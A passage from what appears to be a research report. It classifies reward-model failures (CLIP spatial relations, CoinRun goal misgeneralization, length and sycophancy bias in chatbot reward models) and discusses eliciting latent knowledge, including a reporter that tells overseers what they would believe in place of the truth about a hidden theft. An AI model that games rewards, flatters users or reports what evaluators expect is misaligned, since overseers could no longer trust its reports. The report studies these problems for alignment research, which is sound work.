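This method correctly inferred a preference for pink. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% also got this case right, and at least 98% were right on each of the three easier ones. Across the four cases, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint method's inferences and 0.757 with the standard method's, though four cases are very few for a correlation.

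The robot's representation is richer than the walker's here, so a better encoder would not help. By the definitions used so far, this is a fitting gap, because the reward "pink is better" was available to the standard method. But more paths through mazes where only a notch leads to pink would make the wrong answer look more certain. The walker might also still appear rational, since walking to yellow is sensible for someone who prefers yellow. A maze with an open route to pink is informative because the walker's choice there doesn't depend on noticing the notches.

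## Which recorded failures pass which tests?

Researchers who publish a failure usually want to fix it or warn about it, and they run the tests that serve that purpose, so few published failures have been tested in all four ways: with a probe, an intervention, new data and a changed representation. Where the deciding test is missing, the verdict below is "undetermined", even if the researchers had a plausible guess.

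### CLIP as a reward for poses and grid worlds

The simulated humanoid learned to kneel from one sentence, but it never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg, and it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of attempts. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the humanoid has round feet. If so, that failure is not evidence against the reward. They think crossed arms and hands on hips look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell them apart.

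This conjecture leaves open where the difference disappears. CLIP might give both poses nearly the same image latent, or the latents might differ in a direction that the sentence doesn't pick out. A probe could help settle this, and the researchers had collected the right kind of data for each task, namely labelled pictures that did or didn't show the goal. They used such pictures to measure how far CLIP's reward was from the human labels. For a goal that is either reached or not, the distance is

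$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and label. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, and about 0.71 means no relation.

One experiment on kneeling changed only the readout. The researchers moved each image latent part of the way towards the line through the text latents for "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling", which removes some of the variation unrelated to kneeling. The distance to the human labels fell for every size of CLIP, and fell most for the small ones, so part of the plain cosine's error on kneeling was a readout gap. More realistic colours raised success at kneeling from 36% to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. But these changes altered the encoder's input images, so they could have fixed either kind of gap.

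In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried CLIP's reward in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles drawn as coloured shapes on a grid. One goal sentence stated that the red triangle had opened the door and reached the green square. The agents made no progress on any task. The researchers suspect that CLIP is weak at spatial reasoning and that the drawings are too abstract for it.

The result doesn't test either suspicion, though both are reasonable. On two of the three tasks, an agent trained on the game's own reward, which arrives only at the end, also made no progress. Agents solved these tasks when short programs read the simulator's state and rewarded intermediate steps such as picking up a key. CLIP could have scored the final picture correctly and still given the agent no guidance before that point. Some goal sentences also described past events, such as moving a ball away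 from a door, which a single picture may not show.

### Where CLIP loses left and right

Benchmarks of spatial relations test the suspicion about CLIP more directly. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed pairs of household objects in arrangements such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. Each of the 820 photographs came with four captions that differed only in the preposition. Two CLIP models chose the right caption for 31% and 26% of the photographs. Guessing gives 25%, and people scored 100%.

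The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on four million captions containing prepositions, and added a copy of each caption with the preposition reversed. The training loss stayed at 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed copies. CLIP narrowed the choice to the two versions of a caption but could not learn which was right, even on its training data. Scarce data can't explain this, because a model with too few examples normally fits the ones it has.

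It is tempting to conclude that the concept was missing. However, fine-tuning kept the form of the score, a cosine between one image vector and one text vector. The captions also came from the web, where "left" can mean the viewer's left or the subject's. And when Kamath and colleagues replaced "behind" with "in the background", accuracy on a choice between two captions rose from 52% to 67%. The images hadn't changed, so their latents must have contained some spatial information that the first wording didn't reach. ("Background" may be a special case, since it is four times as common in the training captions as all the other prepositions in the study combined.)

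In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) ran the missing probes on ten encoders of this type, each of which computes a latent for each image patch and then pools these latents into the single vector that the score uses. They used clean photographs from Kamath and colleagues' collection, as well as pairs of cut-out objects pasted onto a plain background so that only the arrangement varied.

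| Accuracy across ten encoders | Left or right, clean photographs (chance 50%) | Four directions, pasted objects (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's own image-text score | 47–51% | 25–31% |
| Linear probe on the pooled vector | 65–94% | 48–51% |
| Fixed readout of the patches | 89–99% | 81–99% |

On clean photographs, the pooled vector contains information about left and right that the score doesn't use. The probe's error is between 0.06 and 0.35, depending on the encoder, while the score's is about 0.5, so the readout gap is at least roughly 0.15 to 0.44. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also report probe accuracies of 77 to 99%, but they got these by subtracting the latent of the mirrored picture. A reward that receives only one latent per picture can't do this, so the probe errors above are the relevant figures here.

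Using better captions rarely helps. The researchers searched a million captions for each of ten encoders, and for nine of them even the best pair stayed near chance on new photographs. For the tenth, the best pair reached a median of 68%.

With the pasted objects, by contrast, the pooled vector shows almost perfectly whether two objects are side by side or one above the other, but on nine encoders no probe found which object was on which side. The probe scored about 50%, the score expected from identifying the axis correctly and guessing the direction. The researchers also tried three kinds of nonlinear probe. All three recovered an artificial signal as strong as the one the researchers were looking for, with at least 98% accuracy, so weak probes are an unlikely explanation. The patches still contained the relation, but for a reward that receives only the pooled vector, the probes' failure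 is good evidence of a representation gap.

The repair is nevertheless simple and leaves the encoder unchanged. To score "A left of B", it checks whether the patches that resemble B lie further right than those that resemble A:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j \; p_j \cdot (t_B - t_A)$$

Here $x_j$ is the horizontal position of patch $j$ (from −1 to 1), $p_j$ is that patch's latent, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the text latents of the two objects' names. In a search through 118,287 photographs, adding this term (with a rescaling for each picture) raised accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% at telling the right arrangement from the reverse.

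More data did not teach CLIP models to tell left from right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, some on captions that all stated a true spatial relation, and the models still averaged 50% on left and right. However, *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports that small CLIP-style models do learn left and right from one-dimensional synthetic images, even for new pairs of objects. The design can therefore represent the relation, at least for much simpler images.

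The text latent also has problems. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) edited one fact in a caption and tested whether a probe on CLIP's text latent could recover the new value. It compared the probe's above-chance accuracy with that of a probe on a plain list of the caption's words. The ratio was 94% for colours but 19% for spatial relations, and a nonlinear probe did little better on relations. Cutting the caption down to the edited sentence raised the figure for relations to 52%. This may matter for MiniGrid, where the goal sentences combined several events and places.

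None of the probes on CLIP-type models used humanoid poses or MiniGrid drawings, so the verdict on those two failures is undetermined.

### CoinRun agents that run past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

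The reward was correct throughout because the game supplied it. The policy learned the wrong goal, so this isn't strictly a failure of a latent reward. The closest equivalent to a latent reward here is the critic, a part of the agent that predicts how much reward is still to come and helps train the policy. Like a reward head, it turns latents into a number.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also let agents pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent kept running right, although the critic's output was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

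If the critic doesn't respond to the coin, that is consistent with either a missing concept or a badly fitted reward, so the diagnosis depends on whether the latents represent the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* found features in a CoinRun network that detect various objects in the game. But in ordinary levels the coin is always beside the end wall, so a feature that is active there could be detecting the coin or the wall.

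Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that the agent's latents do not represent the coin at all. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert, on levels with the coin in random places. When its input was the raw image, this policy handed over control 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. When its input was only the latents from the agent's penultimate layer, it handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

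This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a labelled probe, which would have had to find the coin. The second policy earned reward for getting the coin, not for detecting it. Because the coin was often on a ledge, asking for help at ledges worked very well, so training did little to make the policy detect the coin even if the latents contained it.

An agent can represent a goal and still ignore it. A related agent, trained to solve mazes with a piece of cheese in the top-right corner, often runs to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) nevertheless identified channels in the agent's network that track the cheese's location, and showed that editing them could partly steer the agent.

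Moving the coin during training works well. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin after exploring, without reward, 50 levels with moved coins.

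In the first two studies, the agents trained on the new levels from the start, so they could form new latents as well as a new policy. Either a missing concept or a badly fitted reward could therefore explain the improvement. It will be unclear which applies to CoinRun until someone freezes the original network, places coins at random on and off ledges, and trains a labelled probe on the latents that the critic receives.

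### The autoencoder that dropped the road tiles

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents on the compressed output of an autoencoder, a network that reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, called a latent, and then rebuilds the frame from it. In a car-racing game, the latent had 32 numbers for each frame of 64 by 64 pixels. The autoencoder failed to reproduce tiles on the road, although the agent earned its reward by driving over them. A similar autoencoder for a shooting game accurately reproduced the brick pattern on the walls, which didn't matter for the task.

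This can happen because the training objective adds up the error over all pixels. A detail that covers 40 of the 4,096 pixels is only about 1% of the image, however important it is for the task. The wall bricks covered much more of the picture.

This may be a representation gap, but a blurred reconstruction shows only that the decoder didn't draw the tiles. Training did as little to make the decoder draw them as it did to make the encoder store them, so the decoder may have left out tiles that the encoder stored. Finding out would require probing both the 32 numbers and the original frames for the tiles. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the autoencoder to help predict rewards too, and warned that it might then need retraining for each new task. They didn't test this fix on the tiles.

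The loss also did limited damage. The driving agent averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game. The game itself computed the reward, and a reward head on the same latents might have been affected more, since it would have had to detect each new tile. The verdict for this case is undetermined.

### Language rewards that favour length or agreement

Reward models for chatbots often give higher scores to longer answers. The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 per character as one of its baselines. Suppose a good answer of 500 characters scores 2.0 and a padded one of 2,500 characters scores 3.0. After the penalty they score 1.5 and 0.5, which is the right order. But if a 2,500-character answer scores 3.5 because the question needs that much detail,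 the penalty lowers its score to 1.0, below the short answer's 1.5.

A more careful correction estimates how the reward varies with length and subtracts only that part. If the corrected scores rank answers better, the original score must have contained information about quality, mixed with a preference for length. Since the score is a function of the latents, they must have contained that information about quality too.

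Several recent methods build on this idea. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) models the effect of length with a network of about 6,400 parameters and obtains less biased reward models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term that discourages the reward model from depending on length, and reports better results than with a plain penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models* targets five kinds of bias at once by adjusting selected neurons during scoring, without changing the weights. If such an edit improves the ranking of answers, the error it removed can't have come from a missing concept.

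Unsurprisingly, models still encode length even when their developers trained them to ignore it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) showed this by using a probe for length to correct the rewards of such models. The corrections were below 10% for shorter answers but reached 20% for long ones in one model. A direct test for quality would compare good and bad answers of equal length. Adding a "helpfulness" vector to the latents, as Nadaf did, doesn't replace this comparison.

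New training data also helps. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used a reward model to find its own mistakes. They had a language model write answers that should be good, but at each step they picked a likely next word that lowered the reward. They did the reverse for bad answers. Then they added the wrongly scored answers to the training data and retrained the reward model. On average it became more robust to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, and it stayed as accurate on ordinary answers. But because they retrained the whole network, the result doesn't show whether the original model lacked a concept or had a badly fitted reward.

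Changing the representation alone did not remove the bias. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, an ensemble of reward models from several pretraining runs still doubled the length of summaries. The evidence points to a fitting gap for length. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because human judges sometimes prefer a longer answer that is no better. That part still counts as a fitting gap under this report's definitions, since a head fitted to correct labels could do better, but engineers would have to change the labels to close it.

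Labels matter even more for agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. If the judges can't tell that the agreeable answer is wrong, the labels will favor agreement however good the latents are. We can't tell whether agreement bias comes from a missing concept or a badly fitted reward without probing for correctness in the latents that the reward head receives. That test would need answers with independently checked facts, in which agreement and correctness vary separately.

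### The verdicts side by side

The table adds the failures from earlier sections. A dash means that the published work didn't include the test or didn't need it.

| Failure | Probe | Intervention | New data | Changed representation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, left and right in clean photographs | Succeeds | Mirroring the picture leaves the score at chance | No help | Patch latents help | Readout gap |
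| CLIP, left and right with pasted objects | Fails, though it finds planted signals | Moving the objects hardly affects the choice of caption | – | Patch latents help | Representation gap |
| CLIP, humanoid arm poses | – | – | – | – | Undetermined |
| CLIP, MiniGrid | – | – | – | – | Undetermined |
| CoinRun | Indirect only | Coin doesn't affect the critic | Helps, with the whole network in training | – | Undetermined |
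| Autoencoder and road tiles | – | – | – | Proposed only | Undetermined |
| Language rewards, length | Finds length | Small corrections reduce the bias | Helps | New pretraining runs don't remove it | Probably a fitting gap |
| Language rewards, agreement | – | – | – | – | Undetermined |
| CLIP, colours and objects | Succeeds | Swapping colours in the caption leaves the choice near chance | A linear map works on familiar pairs | – | Readout gap |
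| Latent distance in TwoRoom | Succeeds | – | A new cost works | – | Readout gap |
| Reacher | – | – | Helps little | Removing inputs helps | Fitting gap |
| Feeding | – | – | Helps partly | – | Fitting gap |
| Feeding with the food hidden | – | – | – | Restoring the food features helps | Representation gap |
| Itch scratching | – | – | No help | A computed input helps | Probably a fitting gap |
| Grid worlds with rippling water | – | – | Better comparisons help | – | Fitting gap |
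| A language model's own probabilities as reward | – | Paraphrasing reverses the ranking | – | – | Fitting gap |
| Velocity from a single frame | Fails | – | – | True velocities repair the latents, not the control | Representation gap |

Nine of the twelve decided cases are readout or fitting gaps, in which the reward fails to use information it already has. In the grid worlds, for example, Chen and colleagues found that the results depended mainly on how many of the five training runs settled on the misleading feature. The runs that avoided it had the same kind of network and the same inputs, so both were good enough.

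The pattern is probably less common than this count suggests. It is harder to show that a concept is absent than that it is present, so representation gaps are more likely to be classified as "undetermined". If all five undetermined cases were representation gaps, the totals would be nine and eight.

The choice of experiments also makes representation gaps rarer in the record. A frozen encoder with a new head that takes little compute to train makes an attractive paper, while an encoder that no head can fix may just be replaced without a published report. In the robot tasks, researchers usually gave the reward every input it needed, which rules out a representation gap. All three representation gaps in the table come from experiments in which researchers controlled what the input showed, by hiding the food, supplying a single frame, or pasting objects onto a plain background. The rows also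 aren't independent, since five concern CLIP or its relatives and four come from one study of simulated robots.

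## Do the tests still work when nobody can label the concept?

The tests mostly don't work when nobody can label the concept, because the probes, interventions and refits described so far all depended on someone who could tell a real grasp from a fake one, with a touch sensor if necessary. If people misjudge the scenes where the concept and its stand-in differ, a reward can pass every test and still track the stand-in.

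### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary security system that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. A predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks perfect.

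The predictor may still have inferred the theft while making its prediction. Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a painted screen that later rips. A predictor that predicts the rip must represent the screen in some form. Christiano and colleagues use "knows" in roughly this sense, meaning that some feature of a model's computation reliably varies with a fact and improves the model's predictions.

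Engineers could train a reporter, a second head on the predictor's latents that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A reporter is a kind of probe, and it is also a reward head if the system uses its answers to choose actions. The engineers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would fit those labels. The direct translator converts the predictor's own encoding of the diamond's location into an answer. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

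| Scene | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Hidden theft | Gone | Present | Gone | Present |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of scene, the reporters have the same loss, and nobody knows which one training would produce.

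### Why a probe can pass for the wrong reason

The gripper had the same problem with holding and covering, but the engineers could film hovering hands and label them correctly. With the vault, people mislabel any scene that separates the two reporters, so adding such scenes favours the wrong reporter. Suppose 1,000 labelled scenes include 10 hidden thefts. The direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so an engineer who picks the higher scorer picks the wrong reporter. Held-out scenes don't help if the same people labelled them.

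A probe can score highly even when the latents don't contain the answer. Suppose an encoder keeps only the predicted video. When the video is a convincing fake, the latents contain no sign that the diamond is gone, so there is a representation gap. The human simulator would still match every label, because it needs only the video. A probe's error limits the representation gap only for what its labels track, which here is what people believe.

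The other tests have the same weakness. A direction fitted to human labels may encode what people would believe, so editing the latents along it would test the reward's response to that belief rather than to the diamond. Refitting the head on more human labels would reduce the measured error to zero, which would look like repairing a fitting gap.

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the scene truthfully. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and misses it. The operator labels the scene correctly, so training penalizes a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would get every training scene right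 and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

### Tests that need no answer key

Some tests look at how a reporter reaches its answers. A preference for fast reporters might favour the direct translator when the predictor is simple, but it favours the human simulator once the predictor is detailed enough. Although the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole understanding of the scene, the computation this takes depends mainly on the person being simulated, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the predictor stores what is at every point of a vault measuring 10 metres in each direction. A translator that checks every point for the diamond must check a million points at a resolution of 10 centimetres and a billion at 1 centimetre, while the simulator's work stays the same.

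Another test compares two nearly identical scenes, with tampering visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it is probably simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, though they describe their argument as far from watertight. In December 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case.

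### An ontology mismatch without a missing concept

Christiano and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an "ontology mismatch". People might think about solid objects while the predictor models atoms, or the predictor might forecast a society from large-scale regularities without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, where people might not recognise the predictor's intermediate quantities as abstractions.

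In each case, they assume that a correct translation exists, meaning that some function of the predictor's latents gives the right answer. In the strict sense of ontology mismatch, which is a representation gap, no such function exists, so the two uses of the term are close to opposites. The reporter's error on hidden thefts is a fitting gap if its readout class includes the direct translator. If the translator is too complex for that class, at least some of the error may be a readout gap.

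Fixing a translation problem requires a way to select the right reporter, not another encoder or sensor. A more capable predictor could make that selection harder. Christiano and colleagues think models may become less comprehensible as they approach and surpass human abilities.

### Finding a glider without a label

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates such a hidden concept with a small example. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square to the right and one down every four steps.

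Suppose scientists cannot see the grid but have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its own cell is alive, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists guess that an object travels between the sensors and call it a glider, without knowing what it consists of.

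They then train a network to generate realistic sensor readings, and it does this by simulating the grid. Its latents contain every glider exactly, so there is no representation gap. But no single latent represents "glider". The concept is an arrangement of five cells that can appear anywhere along the diagonal, and a single weighted sum of the cells can't detect it in every position.

The scientists can't label gliders either, because they have only sensor readings. By the figures above, about one in a hundred A-then-B firings is a coincidence. A probe trained to detect these firings would be right about gliders 99% of the time on ordinary data, but it would also accept anything else that set off both sensors at the right interval.

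The Center proposes looking for an explanation of the correlation inside the network. If every cell were independent, the sensors would be too. Two events explain the excess firings: the five cells of a glider appear at the start, and nothing blocks their path. For any new pair of firings, the scientists can check whether both events occurred in the simulation, without needing anyone to label gliders. If both occurred, a glider caused the firings.

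However, this explanation also includes the way gliders normally arise, by chance at the start. A glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders, makes real gliders another way, and the check would reject them. The Alignment Research Center concedes that it would then have an anomaly detector rather than a glider detector. The same flaw in a reward for the vault would penalise any new way of keeping the diamond safe, including good ones. A possible remedy is to look for the latest common cause of both firings, which would be the glider itself rather than the gun, but the Center was unsure whether this would work.

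### When a linear translation is enough

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, interpret feedback based on what evaluators believed when they gave it. If people praised a hovering hand because they thought it was holding the object, their praise is evidence that they value holding.

Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the features a person cares about, as they really are in an episode $\xi$, and let $R$ be the value placed on each feature. The episode's true value is $\lambda(\xi) \cdot R$. The person sees only an observation $o$, believes that the features are $\epsilon(o)$, and gives the score $\epsilon(o) \cdot R$. The model has its own features, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ for what happened and $\hat\epsilon(o)$ for what the person thinks happened. Lang and Forré's result needs two conditions:

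- One matrix $\Psi$ translates the model's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes: $\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)$ and $\Psi\hat\epsilon(o) = \epsilon(o)$.
- Every $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the belief vectors, $\sum_o c_o\, \hat\epsilon(o)$.

Any linear reward $\hat r$ that reproduces all the person's scores from $\hat\epsilon(o)$ then gives the true value of every episode:

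$$\hat\lambda(\xi)\cdot\hat r \;=\; \sum_o c_o\,\hat\epsilon(o)\cdot\hat r \;=\; \sum_o c_o\,\epsilon(o)\cdot R \;=\; \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi)\cdot R \;=\; \lambda(\xi)\cdot R$$

Nobody needs to know $\Psi$, as long as it exists.

In the gripper example, suppose the model's features are (covering, holding), each 0 or 1, and people care only about holding. A hovering hand has features $(1, 0)$, and fooled evaluators score it 1. Ordinary fitting pairs that score with $(1, 0)$, so the learned reward favors covering. Lang and Forré would pair it with $(1, 1)$, the scene the evaluators thought they saw. If the evaluators also give 1 to a grasp filmed from the side, $(0, 1)$, the only linear reward that fits both scores has weights $(0, 1)$, so it gives the hovering hand 0. Without the side view, the second condition fails and a reward for covering still fits.

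In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, and the feedback is compatible with a reward that favours such flaws. Adding another piece of code, whose flaw the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity. The method can therefore correct for mistakes in some scenes, but in these examples people have to recognise the concept in at least one.

The assumptions are demanding. The person's values must be linear in the features, the scores must be known exactly, and the translation must be exact and linear. Lang and Forré hope for such a translation because there is evidence that language models represent many human concepts linearly. That evidence is limited, since linear probes can succeed on familiar combinations and fail on new ones. Lang and Forré consider obtaining $\hat\epsilon$ the most speculative step. They suggest prompting a capable model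 to think like a typical evaluator, but note that this might change its outputs without changing its internal representations. The work is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that a real model meets the conditions.

### Can an encoder that keeps everything lack a concept?

If an encoder discards nothing, its latents determine everything that its input determines. One could object that a missing concept then differs from a badly fitted reward only in how hard the concept is to read from the latents. The coded messages that Xu and colleagues describe supply the main premise of this objection, and the theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues about unrestricted alignment maps also supports it. Computation is also central for Christiano and colleagues, who require a solution that needs little more of it than the original model.

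In mathematics, to take an extreme case, the wording of a conjecture determines whether it is true. An encoder that stores the wording therefore has no representation gap for truth, but the readout might have to find a proof.

Encoders do discard information, as CLIP's pooled vector seems to have done with left and right in the pictures of pasted objects. The objection is correct for an encoder that keeps everything. In that case, engineers have to limit the readout class to heads that are practical to train and run. A concept that none of those heads can recover leaves a readout gap, and a new encoder may be the easiest repair even though the old one lost no information.

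### Is the difference only a matter of degree?

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is actually many problems of varying difficulty. In the easy cases, one theory reduces neatly to another, as when a model replaces atoms with subatomic particles. In the hardest cases, the theories' concepts may have no common measure.

The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and questioned whether anyone could make this distinction at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines an official who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions. If someone complies, the official can't tell whether that person has given up the old concepts or merely attached new words to them. In a passage that George Wrisley quotes, Davidson concludes that when others think differently from us, no evidence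 can force us to place the difference in our beliefs rather than our concepts.

The point about degree is easy to accept because the three gaps are already quantities. The choice of repair depends on their sizes, whether or not anyone would call the concept "missing".

Davidson's argument is harder to answer. His interpreter has only a speaker's words and behaviour to go on, and has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Engineers can also freeze an encoder, replace its head and measure what changes, but that measurement needs correct labels. Without them, engineers have only a reporter's answers to judge by, which puts them in much the same position as the interpreter.

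### What if the old concept has no single counterpart?

The remaining objection is that there may be no correct translation. De Blanc warned that an agent's old goal may be undefined in its new model of the world, and philosophers of science have made similar claims about scientific terms. Thomas Kuhn held that words such as "mass" attach to nature differently after a scientific revolution, a view that *Meaning spaces* discusses as instability of reference. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that "mass" in Newton's physics partially refers to two quantities in Einstein's, proper mass and relativistic mass, and that there is no fact about which one it meant. If the same is true of a concept in a reward, there is no correct answer for a probe to recover.

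In a small example from de Blanc, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, then learns that there are five. De Blanc's algorithm looks for the mapping between the two models that lets each best simulate the other. It maps the new middle square almost equally to the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. It maps the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so a goal of standing at that end survives intact. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the middle square would now be worth 0.503, and no experiment could show whether the agent had "really" reached its goal there.

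The best reply this suggests is that indeterminacy in some cases need not affect the ones that matter. Papineau (1996) argues that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions but usually still have determinate reference. Where they don't, people have to refine the term. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes to count an old term as referring if its referent can be specified within the range where the old theory was accurate. Field's two masses differ by 129% at nine tenths of the speed of light but by only about 0.5% at one tenth, so a limit on the mass of a robot's load would mean the same thing under either reading.

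*Natural Latents* gives a guarantee for some concepts. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, where each agent's latents account for all the dependence between the parts. If a latent in one agent's model can also be determined from either part alone, it must be a function of the other agent's latents. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies because it can be determined from either of two well-separated portions of the gas. Many situations have no such latent. The diamond's presence fails the condition if one of the parts is the camera footage, because footage from a tampered camera doesn't show whether the diamond is there.

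Christiano and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by counting only unambiguous failures. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the diamond is gone under any reasonable translation, so a reporter that still answers "present" is wrong. If reasonable translations disagree about a case, as they do about the middle square, the designers have to decide what the reward should be there before they can test whether the latents support it.
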